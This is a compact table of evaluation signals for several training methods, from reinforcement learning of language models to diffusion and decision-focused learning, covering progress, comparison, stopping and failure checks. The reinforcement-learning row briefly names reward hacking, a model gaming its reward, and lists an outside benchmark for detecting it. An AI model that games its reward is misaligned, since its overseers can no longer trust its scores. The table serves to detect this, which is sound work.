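In the table, "better than another run" applies only when both runs are tested on the same items with the same settings, and "time to stop" applies only when there is a trend over several evaluations.

| Method | Is it learning? | Is it better than another run? | Is it time to stop? | Is it broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning of language models | Held-out success rate | Paired test on held-out questions, with repeated runs to compare recipes | Held-out success is flat or falling, or the fitted curve leaves little to gain | Entropy, same-reward groups, mismatch and answers cut off, plus an outside benchmark for reward hacking |
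| On-policy distillation | Exact KL divergence on fixed answers, and task accuracy | Task accuracy, since KL values for different teachers aren't comparable | Task accuracy is flat, even if KL still falls | Answer length, repetition and mismatched tokenizers |
| Score matching and diffusion | Held-out loss at fixed noise levels | Image quality, or the gap to the estimated optimal loss at each noise level if the data are the same | Held-out loss rises, or image quality is flat | Loss at each noise level, and copies of training images |
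| One-step image generators | FID on a fixed number of images | FID at each model's best guidance scale, and a distance based on a second image network | FID and the second distance are both flat | Recall, and a look at the images for missing variety |
| Temporal-difference learning | Predictions compared with rewards from fresh simulator runs | The same comparison from the same starting states | The prediction error is flat | Predictions that keep growing |
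| Decision-focused learning | Cost of decisions in held-out scenarios | Difference in cost, scenario by scenario | Held-out cost is flat or rising | Cost above that of a simple rule, such as repairing everything |
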